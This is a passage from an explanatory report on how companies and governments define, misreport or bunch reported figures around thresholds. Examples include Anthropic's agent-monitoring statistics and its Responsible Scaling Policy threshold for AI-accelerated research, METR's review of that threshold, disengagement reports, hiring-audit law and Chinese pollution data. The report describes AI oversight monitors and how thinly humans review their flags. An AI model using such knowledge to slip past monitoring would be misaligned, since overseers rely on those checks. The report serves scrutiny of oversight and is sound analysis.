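The 26% is reasonable evidence of a trend inside one company, as long as the categories and the judge stay the same, but it can't yet support comparisons between companies. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, says outside verification would need a common method and a check of the judge by a third party or another company's model. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access to its internal data. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, evidence about automated AI research currently depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

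Anthropic's oversight figures also depend on what counts as a review. Reuters reports that the company screens every action its AI agents take before they carry it out, and that it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August. Software does this screening. A second system examines completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, according to IT之家, and about 50 of those go to a human reviewer. Anthropic reviews 100% of its agents' actions if automated checks count, but if only human reading counts, it reviews about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts and a far smaller share of everything the agents do. Anthropic disclosed both numbers voluntarily. If a law required only "the share of AI actions reviewed," a company could report 100% without disclosing how much people had read.

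### California's disengagement reports

California has required a count of human interventions for more than a decade. Companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads must tell the Department of Motor Vehicles each year how far the cars drove and how often they "disengaged". The rules define a disengagement as a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology failed, or because safe operation required the test driver to take immediate control.

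The second half of this definition leaves a lot to the company's judgment. Google's first report, which covered September 2014 to November 2015, listed 341 disengagements in about 424,000 miles. Google explained that its cars left autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons that it did not have to report. When a driver took over, the company simulated what the car would have done alone to help judge whether safety had required the takeover. This is a sensible way to study a near miss, but it means that the company's safety record depended partly on results from its own software.

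Apple's figures changed far more when it altered its criterion. It reported roughly one disengagement per mile for 2018 as a whole. In the middle of that year it began to count separately the disengagements it considered important, and those occurred about once every 2,000 miles. Tesla reported no autonomous miles in most years because it classified its system as driver assistance, which the rules don't cover.

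Journalists nevertheless divided miles by disengagements and ranked the companies. In the 2019 table, the Chinese company Baidu came first with 18,050 miles per disengagement, up from about 206 the year before. Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, had 13,219. But Baidu had driven only 108,300 miles and reported six disengagements, while Waymo had driven 1.45 million miles and reported 110. With so few disengagements, Baidu's underlying rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 8,000 to 49,000 miles per disengagement. The ranking also ignored where the cars drove, so a company could climb it by testing on quiet suburban roads. It could also climb by telling drivers to wait a little longer before taking over, which would have made the tests more dangerous.

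The disengagement count became less relevant as the technology improved. It covers only testing, so it leaves out the miles a company drives once it has a permit to offer a commercial service. It also leaves out most remote help, because a car that asks a distant employee for advice stays in autonomous mode. In 2023 the New York Times reported that staff at Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, intervened to help its cars every 2.5 to five miles. Cruise's chief executive replied that the cars had remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time.

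Companies still owed the annual report on 1 January 2026, for the testing year that ended in November 2025. In April 2025, the department proposed replacing it with reporting on events such as system failures, hard braking and vehicles that stop and can't move. Most of these are easier to define than a driver's reasons for taking over, although a company would still have to decide what counts as a system failure.

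### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

Under Local Law 144, New York City employers decide whether they have anything to report. The law, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias each year by comparing how often it selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

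But the law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and the city's rules define that phrase narrowly. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters give the score the same weight as several other factors can conclude that the law does not apply. Outsiders cannot easily find out how much weight recruiters give the score, so an employer can avoid the audit by describing its recruiters as more independent than they are.

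In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) examined how this worked in the law's first months. They had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, much as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13, both under 5%. The researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, a situation they called "null compliance". An employer with no audit online might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law did not cover its tool, or might be ignoring its duties.

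Nearly all the audits they did find showed selection-rate ratios above 0.8, the line US employment lawyers commonly use as a warning of discrimination. These tools may have been fair, but the published audits are probably not typical of the tools in use, because an employer with a bad result has more reason to stop using the tool or decide that the law never covered it.

The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department that enforces the law had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same 32. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls did not reach the right office. The department agreed to most of the audit's recommendations,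 which concern complaints and inspections. These recommendations should catch more employers who plainly ignore the law, but they leave the scope test in place, and employers are still the first to apply it.

### Innocent reasons for a definition

No definition of AI work is neutral. Researchers can count tasks to study how often employees use AI, but hours are a better measure of how much labour it replaces. An employer that leaves a tool out of a bias audit may have correctly concluded that the rules don't cover it.

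Companies also choose definitions that make them look worse, at least to some readers. Anthropic's measured figure for AI-written code was lower than its leaders' estimate. When Anthropic calculated that 6% of its computing power for AI research went to safety, it left out work that advanced safety and capability equally. Other inconsistencies look like carelessness. *When AI builds itself* compares the eightfold code output with 2021–2025 in its introduction but with 2024 later on, with no obvious benefit to the company.

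Some definitions also need to change. Once AI writes nearly all of a company's code, its share of lines can hardly rise, and the company would be right to switch to another measure. A new definition is more suspicious if the company introduces it just before a penalty or a share sale, if it moves the figure in a convenient direction, and if it replaces the old series without an overlap. Apple's new criterion did move its figure in a convenient direction, but Apple explained the change to the regulator and also supplied the full count, so anyone could see how much of the improvement came from the definition.

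## Reporting a false or convenient figure

A reporting party can supply a false number even when everyone agrees on what to count. This is hard to study because researchers rarely know the true value. The best evidence comes from national growth statistics. Governments gain prestige and votes from high growth, and they employ the people who calculate it. But growth also shows up in records that those people don't control.

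### Night lights and reported growth

In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) compared gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, with the night-time light that satellites record over the country. A country usually gets brighter as its economy grows, because factories, shops, roads and homes all need lighting. The Becker Friedman Institute, in a summary of the research with the same title, calls the light measurements largely immune to manipulation.

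Martinez began with democracies, where a free press and an opposition make false statistics harder to sustain, and worked out how light and reported GDP move together there. Economists express this as an elasticity, the percentage by which reported GDP rises when light rises by 1%. The next step was to let the elasticity vary with how authoritarian a government is. In simplified form, the equation is

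log(reported GDP) = a + (b + c × autocracy) × log(light)

where autocracy is a score that is zero for the freest countries. The term a adjusts for each country's usual level and for each year, so the method compares a country's growth in GDP with its own growth in light. It doesn't matter that some countries are always brighter than others of similar wealth. If light meant the same everywhere and all governments were equally honest, c would be zero. Martinez found that it is positive, which means that autocracies report more growth than democracies for the same increase in light.

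The last step is to treat this difference as exaggeration. Suppose light increases by 10% in two countries, and the democracy reports growth of 3% while the autocracy reports 4.05%. If both really grew by 3%, the autocracy has overstated its growth by 35%, which is Martinez's estimate for autocracies in general. An autocracy whose economy grew by 4% a year would report 5.4%. After twenty years, it would claim its economy had almost tripled when it had slightly more than doubled.

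The relationship between light and GDP may, however, differ in autocracies. For example, a country that pumps more oil adds to its GDP without adding many lamps. Martinez found that economic structure, statistical capacity, urbanisation and electrification could not explain the result, but differences that nobody has measured still might.

The timing of the gap is stronger evidence. It widens in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country stops qualifying for foreign aid and so has less reason to look poor. A country's mix of industries doesn't change just before an election, but government spending might, and a pay rise for civil servants adds to GDP without adding any light.

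In the Harris School of Public Policy interview *Luis Martinez exposes way dictators exaggerate economic performance*, Martinez explains that autocracies mostly inflate the public investment and government consumption parts of GDP, which outsiders cannot check. They avoid inflating foreign trade because other parties can check it. A check on one part of a statistic may therefore protect only that part.

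The 35% figure is relative to democracies, so if democracies also exaggerate, autocracies exaggerate by more than 35%. It is also an average over many governments and years. Night light is too rough a measure to prove that a particular government lied about a particular year.

### China's accounts and its tax records

Local governments in China collect most of the data behind the national accounts, and their superiors reward them for meeting growth targets. The National Bureau of Statistics knows that local governments exaggerate but has no power over them, so it lowers their figures before calculating national GDP. Between 2003 and 2016, the local figures added up to about 5% to 6% more than the national one, according to *Official Statistics Overstate China's Growth Rate*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

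*A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the bureau subtracts enough from local output figures. The researchers recalculated the output of industrial, wholesale and retail firms from value-added tax records. A local official can overstate output without paying anything, but a firm that overstates its sales to the tax office owes more tax. The researchers also estimated GDP from several local indicators that officials are less likely to manipulate.

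The bureau's corrections were roughly accurate until 2008 and too small afterwards. Chen and colleagues estimate that growth between 2008 and 2016 was 1.7 percentage points a year lower than the official rate, and that the investment rate in 2016 was 7 points lower. Their working paper gives a similar figure of 1.8 points for 2010 to 2016. A gap of 1.7 points a year over eight years means the economy was roughly 12% smaller than the official accounts imply.

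Like the regulator who adds 20 points to every insurer's report, the bureau could correct the figures only while the bias was stable. The bias probably grew because local officials' targets became harder to meet after the financial crisis.

Tax records have their own bias, because firms save money by understating their sales. If they always understate by the same proportion, the estimated growth rate is still right. But if evasion became more common after 2008, the method would make growth look slower than it was. The estimate from other indicators is a partial check on this, because it doesn't rely on tax records alone and also suggests that the official corrections were too small.

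### New York's layoff form

New York has tried to use employers' layoff notices to find out how many jobs AI is replacing. Under the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, private companies with at least 50 full-time employees in the state must give notice before large layoffs. Since March 2025, the notice form has included a box for layoffs to which "technological innovation or automation" contributed. An employer that ticks it must name the technology.

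By early 2026, 162 employers had filed more than 750 notices covering nearly 28,300 workers, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* None cited AI. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) still found no notice citing AI in May. In December, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) repeated that no employer had cited AI in the year after the change, but gave no newer total.

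Companies are much more willing to mention AI in public. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, tallies announced job cuts across the United States and the reasons employers give. Giella reports that the firm counted 142,393 cuts attributed to AI in 2026 through the end of November, which was 21% of all announced cuts and more than two and a half times the 54,694 at the same point in 2025. Revell (2026) reported in *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month* that employers cited AI more than any other reason in May.

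Some companies have told their shareholders the same thing. National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026) reports that Oracle's workforce fell by about 21,000 in a year, and quotes the company's statement in its annual filing that AI "has resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce". The payments company Block cut its staff from about 10,000 to fewer than 6,000, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, attributed the cuts to AI in a letter to shareholders.

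### Why no employer ticked the box

Some employers may be hiding the truth, because answering yes can upset the remaining staff and attract journalists and politicians, while answering no has no drawback. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* casts some doubt on this by reporting that the state's labour department often asks employers for more information about their notices and sometimes audits them. But an auditor can count the people who left far more easily than establish why managers let them go. In the model of misreporting, k is close to zero, so even a small g is enough to produce a false answer.

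The question itself is also unclear. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) describes the disclosure as a requirement. National Law Review points out that the legislature never amended the act to include it, so employers may wonder whether they have to answer. They may also wonder what counts as automation, and whether AI must be the only cause or just one of several. If a company's programmers get more done with AI, sales then fall, and the company dismisses a fifth of the programmers, it can truthfully give "economic circumstances" as the reason, although without AI it might have kept more of them.

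How suspicious the zero is depends on how employers read the question. If AI was behind layoffs at 1% of companies like the 162 employers, and all 162 answered honestly, there would be about a 20% chance that none said yes. At 5%, the chance would be about 1 in 4,000. A Gallup poll cited by National Law Review found that 1% of laid-off workers named AI as the primary reason. So the zero is unremarkable if employers ticked the box only when AI was the main cause, but hard to believe if they ticked it whenever AI contributed, as the wording suggests they should.

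The public figures have the opposite weakness. A chief executive who blames AI for layoffs sounds more forward-looking than one who blames weak sales. The counts also include much more than replacement by AI. Lee's *AI Layoffs Tracker* includes layoffs that companies made to pay for AI investment or respond to disruption in their markets. A company that dismisses its event planners to pay for a data centre would appear in that count even if no AI does their work.

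Total layoffs cast some doubt on the public claims too. If AI were causing many extra layoffs, the total should have risen, but CBS News' *U.S. layoffs in 2026 are down nearly 40% from last year* (2026) reported a large fall in July. This is weak evidence, because unusually large federal government cuts had raised the 2025 total. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports a more useful test from Challenger and the labour-data company Lightcast. Under this test, a plan for AI layoffs must name the work that AI changes. An employer that cannot do so probably has another reason for the cuts.

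An unclear question probably explains more of New York's zero than deliberate lying does, and exaggeration explains part of the large public total. The two sets of figures can't confirm this because employers supply both, one to a labour department and the other mainly to investors. The state could at least compare each notice with what the same company told its shareholders. A company that credited AI to shareholders but left the box empty on its notice would need to explain the discrepancy, although the comparison wouldn't show which document was wrong.

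Even an honest and precise answer would leave out many lost jobs. TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026) reports that a nurses' union blames AI for 12 layoffs at a Bronx hospital, but New York requires a notice only when at least 25 people lose their jobs. The form also leaves out jobs that a company doesn't refill when people resign.

### Changes to the law

Several states have passed or are considering laws that would make employers disclose whether AI caused job losses. New York State Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Workforce Impact Transparency Act* (2026) would require each notice to state whether AI or automation caused the losses "in whole or in part" and, if known, the percentage of positions affected. The bill was still in committee in April 2026. Connecticut's requirement took effect in October. *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026), from the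 employment law firm Littler, describes a law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September. The law will require California employers to disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, but it leaves the existing penalties unchanged. Giella reports that it takes effect in July 2027.

New York's legislature passed a broader bill in June 2026. Under New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), companies with more than 50 employees, and all publicly traded ones, would estimate each year how many people they had displaced, hired or not replaced "in full or in part" because of AI. They would also describe any human oversight of their AI. In late August, the bill's sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, according to New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Hochul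 has until the end of the year to decide, and the first reports would be due in March 2027.

This bill settles whether a partial cause counts and covers jobs that companies leave empty. It is much weaker on accuracy. A company that fails to report could pay up to $500 a day, but the bill sets no separate penalty for a poor estimate, and a company gets 90 days to fix a violation. David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, told National Law Review that the data would be inconsistent because most AI tools make workers more productive rather than directly replacing them.

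Two features of the bill do reduce the temptation to misreport. The state would publish totals by industry, region and company size, so a company's answer wouldn't necessarily lead to news coverage of that company. The sponsor, Senator Michelle Hinchey, also dropped the 2025 version's tax on companies that replace workers with AI. Hinchey did so because it wasn't clear where the money should go, but dropping it also removed a reason to underreport, since a company would have paid tax for every displaced worker it reported.

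### Automated moderation in the European Union

Online platforms already report how much of their content moderation they automate. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post or restricts an account must send a statement of reasons to a public database and state whether it used automation. It must also publish regular reports with totals. Both sources cover the same decisions, so anyone can compare the two.

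*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) examined all 353 million statements that eight large platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. It found widespread inconsistencies, most of all at X (formerly Twitter). *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that X's reports mentioned some automation, but its database entries showed none. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive use of fully automated moderation but had marked no database entries as fully automated.

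The European Commission then introduced common templates and definitions for the reports, which took effect in July 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checked the first reports under the new rules against 630 million database entries from the same six months. The reports and the database should show the same number of decisions that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their terms.

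| Platform | Decisions in the database | Decisions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, except advertisements | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| X | none | 20.9 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
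| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |

The figures for automation also disagree. Pinterest, YouTube and LinkedIn claimed much more automation in their reports than in the database. Missing entries can't explain all of this, because the two counts of decisions on YouTube's advertisements are within 2% of each other, but the shares that involved automation are far apart. Facebook and Instagram still had no fully automated entries. X marked nearly all of its entries as not automated, although it made many of the decisions almost as soon as the content appeared, probably too soon for a person to have read it.

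None of this proves that a platform lied. A platform might want to report a high automation figure to impress a regulator with its technology, but tell fewer users that a machine removed their posts because they may then be more likely to appeal. But two teams that use different definitions would produce the same mismatch, and some errors have no obvious benefit to the platform. Snapchat, for example, entered about 1.8 million decisions in the database as responses to notices of illegal content, but only about 3,000 in its report. Carelessness explains much of this better than strategy does, but it is just as misleading to a reader who wants to know how much of the moderation people do.

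The new templates also show how a flattering figure can be correct but useless. Platforms must report their automated systems' accuracy, which is how often they are right, and recall, which is the share of rule-breaking content they catch. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy for content that users post, with a recall of 0.15%. If it used the terms in their normal sense, its system missed nearly all the rule-breaking content. The accuracy is still high because most content breaks no rules, so a system that flagged nothing would also be right nearly all the time.

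The Commission's changes have therefore made the figures easier to compare, but the figures still disagree. Earlier researchers had compared reports by hand, while Trujillo and colleagues could do most of their checks with software. They still had to correct formatting errors first, and several platforms broke down their accuracy figures by country although the rules required a breakdown by language.

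### Which AI figures someone else can check

Comparing two figures from the same platform can show that one is wrong, but not which one. The platform could also distort both in the same way, which the comparison wouldn't reveal. Night lights are a more useful check on governments' figures because the governments under suspicion don't produce them. China's tax records are useful even though they come from inside the country, because the firms that supply them would lose money by exaggerating.

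Some AI-related figures already have an outside check of this kind. Trujillo and colleagues compared the platforms' user numbers with official population statistics. YouTube had reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Adding the country's 8.5 million businesses and 2 million monthly tourists still leaves 1.65 reported users for each possible user. Google, which owns YouTube, blames vague guidance and the difficulty of recognising one person on several devices, although the figures cover only signed-in users.

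Surveys of AI adoption could have a similar check, because companies that sell AI keep records of who uses it. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas suggests that New York work with AI developers to get this data instead of relying mainly on employers. Developers would like to show high use, so their records aren't neutral, but an employer trying to hide its AI use couldn't change them. Usage records still wouldn't show whether AI caused a layoff. Payroll and unemployment-insurance records can confirm how many people left, but not why, so there is no direct check on the answer an employer gives on New York's form.

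Working hours provide a partial check on claims about human review. Suppose an insurer reports that its employees reviewed 200,000 refusals last year, and its payroll shows ten reviewers who each worked 1,600 hours. Even if they did nothing else, they had less than five minutes per refusal on average. The payroll data also comes from the insurer, but it would have to pay wages or taxes for any reviewers it invented. Working hours limit how much careful reading could have taken place, but they can't prove that any did.

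The share of a company's code that AI writes has no such check, because the company holds both the code and the records of who wrote it. The same is true of Anthropic's figure for the research that Claude leads. Outside evaluators such as METR depend on the company for access to its data and permission to publish.

An outside series also works as a check only while those being checked have no reason to manipulate it. If lenders began to set a country's interest rate based on its night lights, its government could leave the street lamps on in empty districts, and economists would need another way to check its growth.

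## Keeping a figure on the right side of a threshold

Many rules take effect at a threshold, so a small change in a figure can matter a great deal to a company near the threshold and not at all to one far from it. Under the law in the first insurance example, an insurer that let AI decide 51% of its claims had to pay for an audit, and one at 49% did not. Insurers at 20% or 90% had little reason to care about a two-point change.

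### How a threshold changes the reports

The model of misreporting can show how far from the line this pressure reaches. Suppose the audit costs an insurer F = 20 (€20,000) a year and the duty begins above 50%. Misreporting costs (k/2)(r − x)² as before, with k = 0.1. The cheapest way for a firm above the line to avoid the audit is to report exactly 50, and this pays as long as

(k/2)(x − 50)² < F

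so a firm misreports if its true share is less than √(2F/k) points above the line, which is 20 points here. A firm with a true share of 51 saves €20,000 at a misreporting cost of €50. At 69 the cost is €18,050, which is still worth paying. At 71 it would be €22,050, so the firm reports 71 and pays for the audit.

With a fee for each percentage point, a regulator who knew the bias could add it back to the reported figure. With a threshold, this doesn't work, because a firm that reports 50 could have a true figure anywhere between 50 and 70. But firms outside that range have no reason to misreport, so a threshold distorts comparisons between firms far from it less than a fee does.

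If ten insurers had a true figure at each percentage point, about 190 firms would join the ten whose true figure is 50 in reporting 50, and none would report a figure from 51 to 69. Real firms differ in what they pay for audits and how easily they can misreport, so that range would not be completely empty. There would still be too many reports just below the threshold, which economists call bunching, and too few just above it.

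Researchers can look for bunching around a threshold without knowing any firm's true value. They only need to assume that true values vary smoothly near the threshold, so that about as many firms should fall just above it as just below.

### China's "blue sky" days

China began publishing a daily air pollution index for its major cities in 2000 and also used it to evaluate local governments. A day with an index of 100 or less counted as a "blue sky" day. From 2003, a city needed at least 80% blue-sky days in a calendar year, among other things, to qualify as a "national environmental protection model city". The government raised this to 85% in 2007. In an ordinary year, that meant 292 blue-sky days at first and 311 later. A day with an index of 101 counted against a city as much as a day with an index of 300.

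There is no natural reason for pollution readings to stop at 100, the cut-off. Time's *More Sketchy Pollution Numbers* describes how Steven Andrews, an American environmental consultant, compared the number of days just below and just above it. In Chengdu in 2007, 52 days fell just below and none just above. Even if a day had been nine times as likely to land just below as just above, the chance of all 52 landing below would be only about 0.4%. This calculation assumes the days are independent, and they aren't, because dirty air often stays for several days, but only very unusual weather would explain Chengdu's figures.

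Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, tested for the same pattern across Chinese cities, using the pollution levels the cities reported daily from 2001 to 2010. They used a discontinuity test, which compares how common readings are just below and just above the cut-off, to check whether the drop between the two was too sharp to be chance. About half of the cities had such a drop in their figures for PM10 (airborne particles up to ten micrometres across).

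They then used a matching method and found that suspicious reports tended to fall on days when the anomaly was hardest to detect. This makes deliberate misreporting a more likely explanation than faulty instruments, whose errors wouldn't cluster on those days. It also suggests that a city could pass the test if it manipulated its data carefully.

*Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2013) also found a significant discontinuity at 100 in the published index for 37 large cities from 2000 to 2009. The two studies use overlapping official data, so they don't confirm each other independently, but the result doesn't depend on one team's choice of cities or method.

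A discontinuity doesn't reveal how many days were false. *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) introduces a statistical method for estimating this and applies it to 111 cities. It estimates that between 4% and 16.8% of Beijing's reported blue-sky days were manipulated each year. Most of the reported days were therefore probably genuine, but a small amount of misreporting can determine whether a city meets a threshold. A city that reported 300 blue-sky days would clear the original 80% threshold by eight days. If 4% of those days were false, the true count would be 288 and the city would have missed the threshold.

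Bunching is better evidence that a threshold influences people than that they are lying. A city that expects a reading of 105 could halt building work for the day and bring it down to 98, and the air really would be cleaner. But a city would need very fine control over its air to do this 52 times without once going slightly over. An insurer has much better control over its share of AI decisions, so bunching among insurers would be harder to interpret. Some of those at 49% might have hired reviewers, while others might only have changed their records.

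In 2012 China's environment ministry announced a network of automatic monitors that send readings to the central government and the public in real time. *E vs G Environmental Policy and Earnings Manipulation in China* explains that continuous monitoring stops local authorities from reporting only the cleaner days or hours, which makes the data much harder to manipulate.

### Growth targets that officials narrowly meet

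Researchers can apply the same test to the growth targets of local governments in China by subtracting each government's target from the growth it reports. If officials inflate the figure slightly when they are about to miss the target, many of the differences will be at or just above zero and very few just below.

But a growth target differs from the pollution cut-off, which was 100 for every city. A local government with a say in its own target can choose one it expects to meet narrowly, which produces bunching without any false figures. Officials who are slightly behind in November can also bring forward a road project planned for January. The extra output is real, but the next year starts with less.

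Tax records like those Chen, Chen and colleagues used can help separate these explanations. If places that narrowly met their targets have lower tax receipts than their reported growth implies, misreporting is the most likely cause. If their receipts match that growth, officials probably set easy targets or changed the timing of real work.

### Anthropic's factor of two

AI developers also set thresholds for themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects overall AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate, automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part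 of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Because AI progress compounds, this is much more than twice the improvement. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient at using it, which together are equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. A year at double the rate is equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

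The earlier rate also needs a definition. The new pace must be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest pace it observed over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much.

Anthropic revised the definition twice within months. The February 2026 version described compressing two years of progress from the 2018–2024 period into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant progress in capabilities. Under the productivity reading, the fourfold productivity gain that its research staff estimated with Mythos Preview would have been well over the threshold.

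The July revision dealt with a harder case, in which progress is steady but would have slowed sharply without AI. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, even if AI had more than doubled the pace that progress would otherwise have had, because the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement and a steady trend may simply continue. The distinction is sensible, but it makes the threshold harder to cross, and it took effect on 8 July, one week before the date the next risk report covered. Anthropic did publish both changes with an explanation, and acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

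Crossing the threshold has moderate consequences. Anthropic plans to have stronger security, complete logs of its AI development and more thorough alignment tests in place by then. It must also get an outside review of any significantly redacted risk report that covers such a model. The policy doesn't require an automatic pause, but Anthropic commits to delaying development where necessary if it has a clear lead over its competitors.

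### Just under two

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the factor below two. SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident in this assessment than before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes different wording in the private version, which METR was able to read. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

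METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The margin of error on METR's own later estimate corresponds to a standard error of about 0.33. If the August indicator was equally uncertain, a value of 1.97 meant about a 46% chance that the true factor was above two. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower this chance somewhat, but readers could not tell from the public wording that the question was so close.

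METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models in use on 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

METR's separate assessment of the company's pace in October produced a wide range of figures. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Brinsa report the following estimates.

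| Estimate of Anthropic's acceleration | Factor |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from the index since October 2025 | 1.9 |
| Its 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same index under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 |
| Values that would not have surprised METR | 1.3 to 3 |

The confidence interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score, but not the choice of models or the assumption about how difficult the benchmark tasks are relative to one another. Changing that assumption accounts for the wider range, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. An analyst who wanted a figure on a particular side of two could find a respectable method that gives one.

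Bot Mutiny also gives two possible explanations for the low figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, part of which was a relatively slow period for Anthropic. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year in METR's baseline period and by 19 points a year afterward, which gives a factor of 1.9. If Anthropic had once sustained 12 points a year without much help from AI, the same rise would give a factor of only about 1.6 under the policy.

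Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, nevertheless concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. As a check, Cotra calculates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall pace. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast. Testing new ideas takes computing power as well as labour, and if the two matter equally, the researchers' speed-up must be the square of that figure, or about four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra estimates that researchers would need to work about ten times as fast today.

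Anthropic's staff said in informal polls in October that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. This is enough to double the pace of progress on Cotra's conversion, but far too little on the one Redwood Research attributes to Anthropic, which requires a speed-up of about 40 times. The polls are weak evidence either way, because staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack. Brinsa reports that METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

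### Anthropic's reasons and its change of position

Anthropic had a reasonable argument for not treating the exact factor as decisive. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the company's description of the threshold as a "potential early warning", not a sign that the danger has arrived. Anthropic worries most about a year in which AI progress is worth a 1,000-fold to 10-billion-fold increase in computing power. If a year at the normal pace is worth a ninefold increase, a year at 1.97 times that pace is worth about 76-fold and a year at twice that pace 81-fold, and no serious danger begins between those two figures.

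But the same arithmetic is less reassuring at the upper end of METR's range. A 1,000-fold year requires only about 3.1 times the normal pace, and METR would not have been surprised by a factor of three. An early warning is useful only if the company gives it while the figure is still uncertain.

The evidence on replacing researchers was further from its threshold. Anthropic tests whether its models can diagnose problems that its staff have already solved, and thinks a score of 85% would indicate a model that could replace its researchers. Its best internal model scored 62.8%. The score depends on the choice of problems, because Anthropic left out those that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably.

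In early November, Anthropic said in the amended prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold. METR published its two documents on 5 November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 9 November, Anthropic stated in its safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The next day, also according to Zinner, Anthropic announced in a second amendment to the prospectus that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

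Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading. The policy also says "observe or expect", so Anthropic applied its own definition. But that definition allowed it to reach either answer for some time. The public statement in August was about the pace so far, while the decision in November was based on expectations.

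None of this shows that Anthropic kept its estimate below two on purpose. A bunching test needs many cases, and this is only one. If fifty developers reported factors between 1.9 and 2.0 and none reported 2.1, readers would have good reason to be suspicious, but some company will always be near a threshold by chance. Anthropic also gave its less flattering private wording to an outside evaluator, and later declared the threshold met when it could have pointed to the lower estimates. But investors may welcome faster progress, so the declaration probably did the company less harm in a prospectus than it would have in a document read only by regulators.

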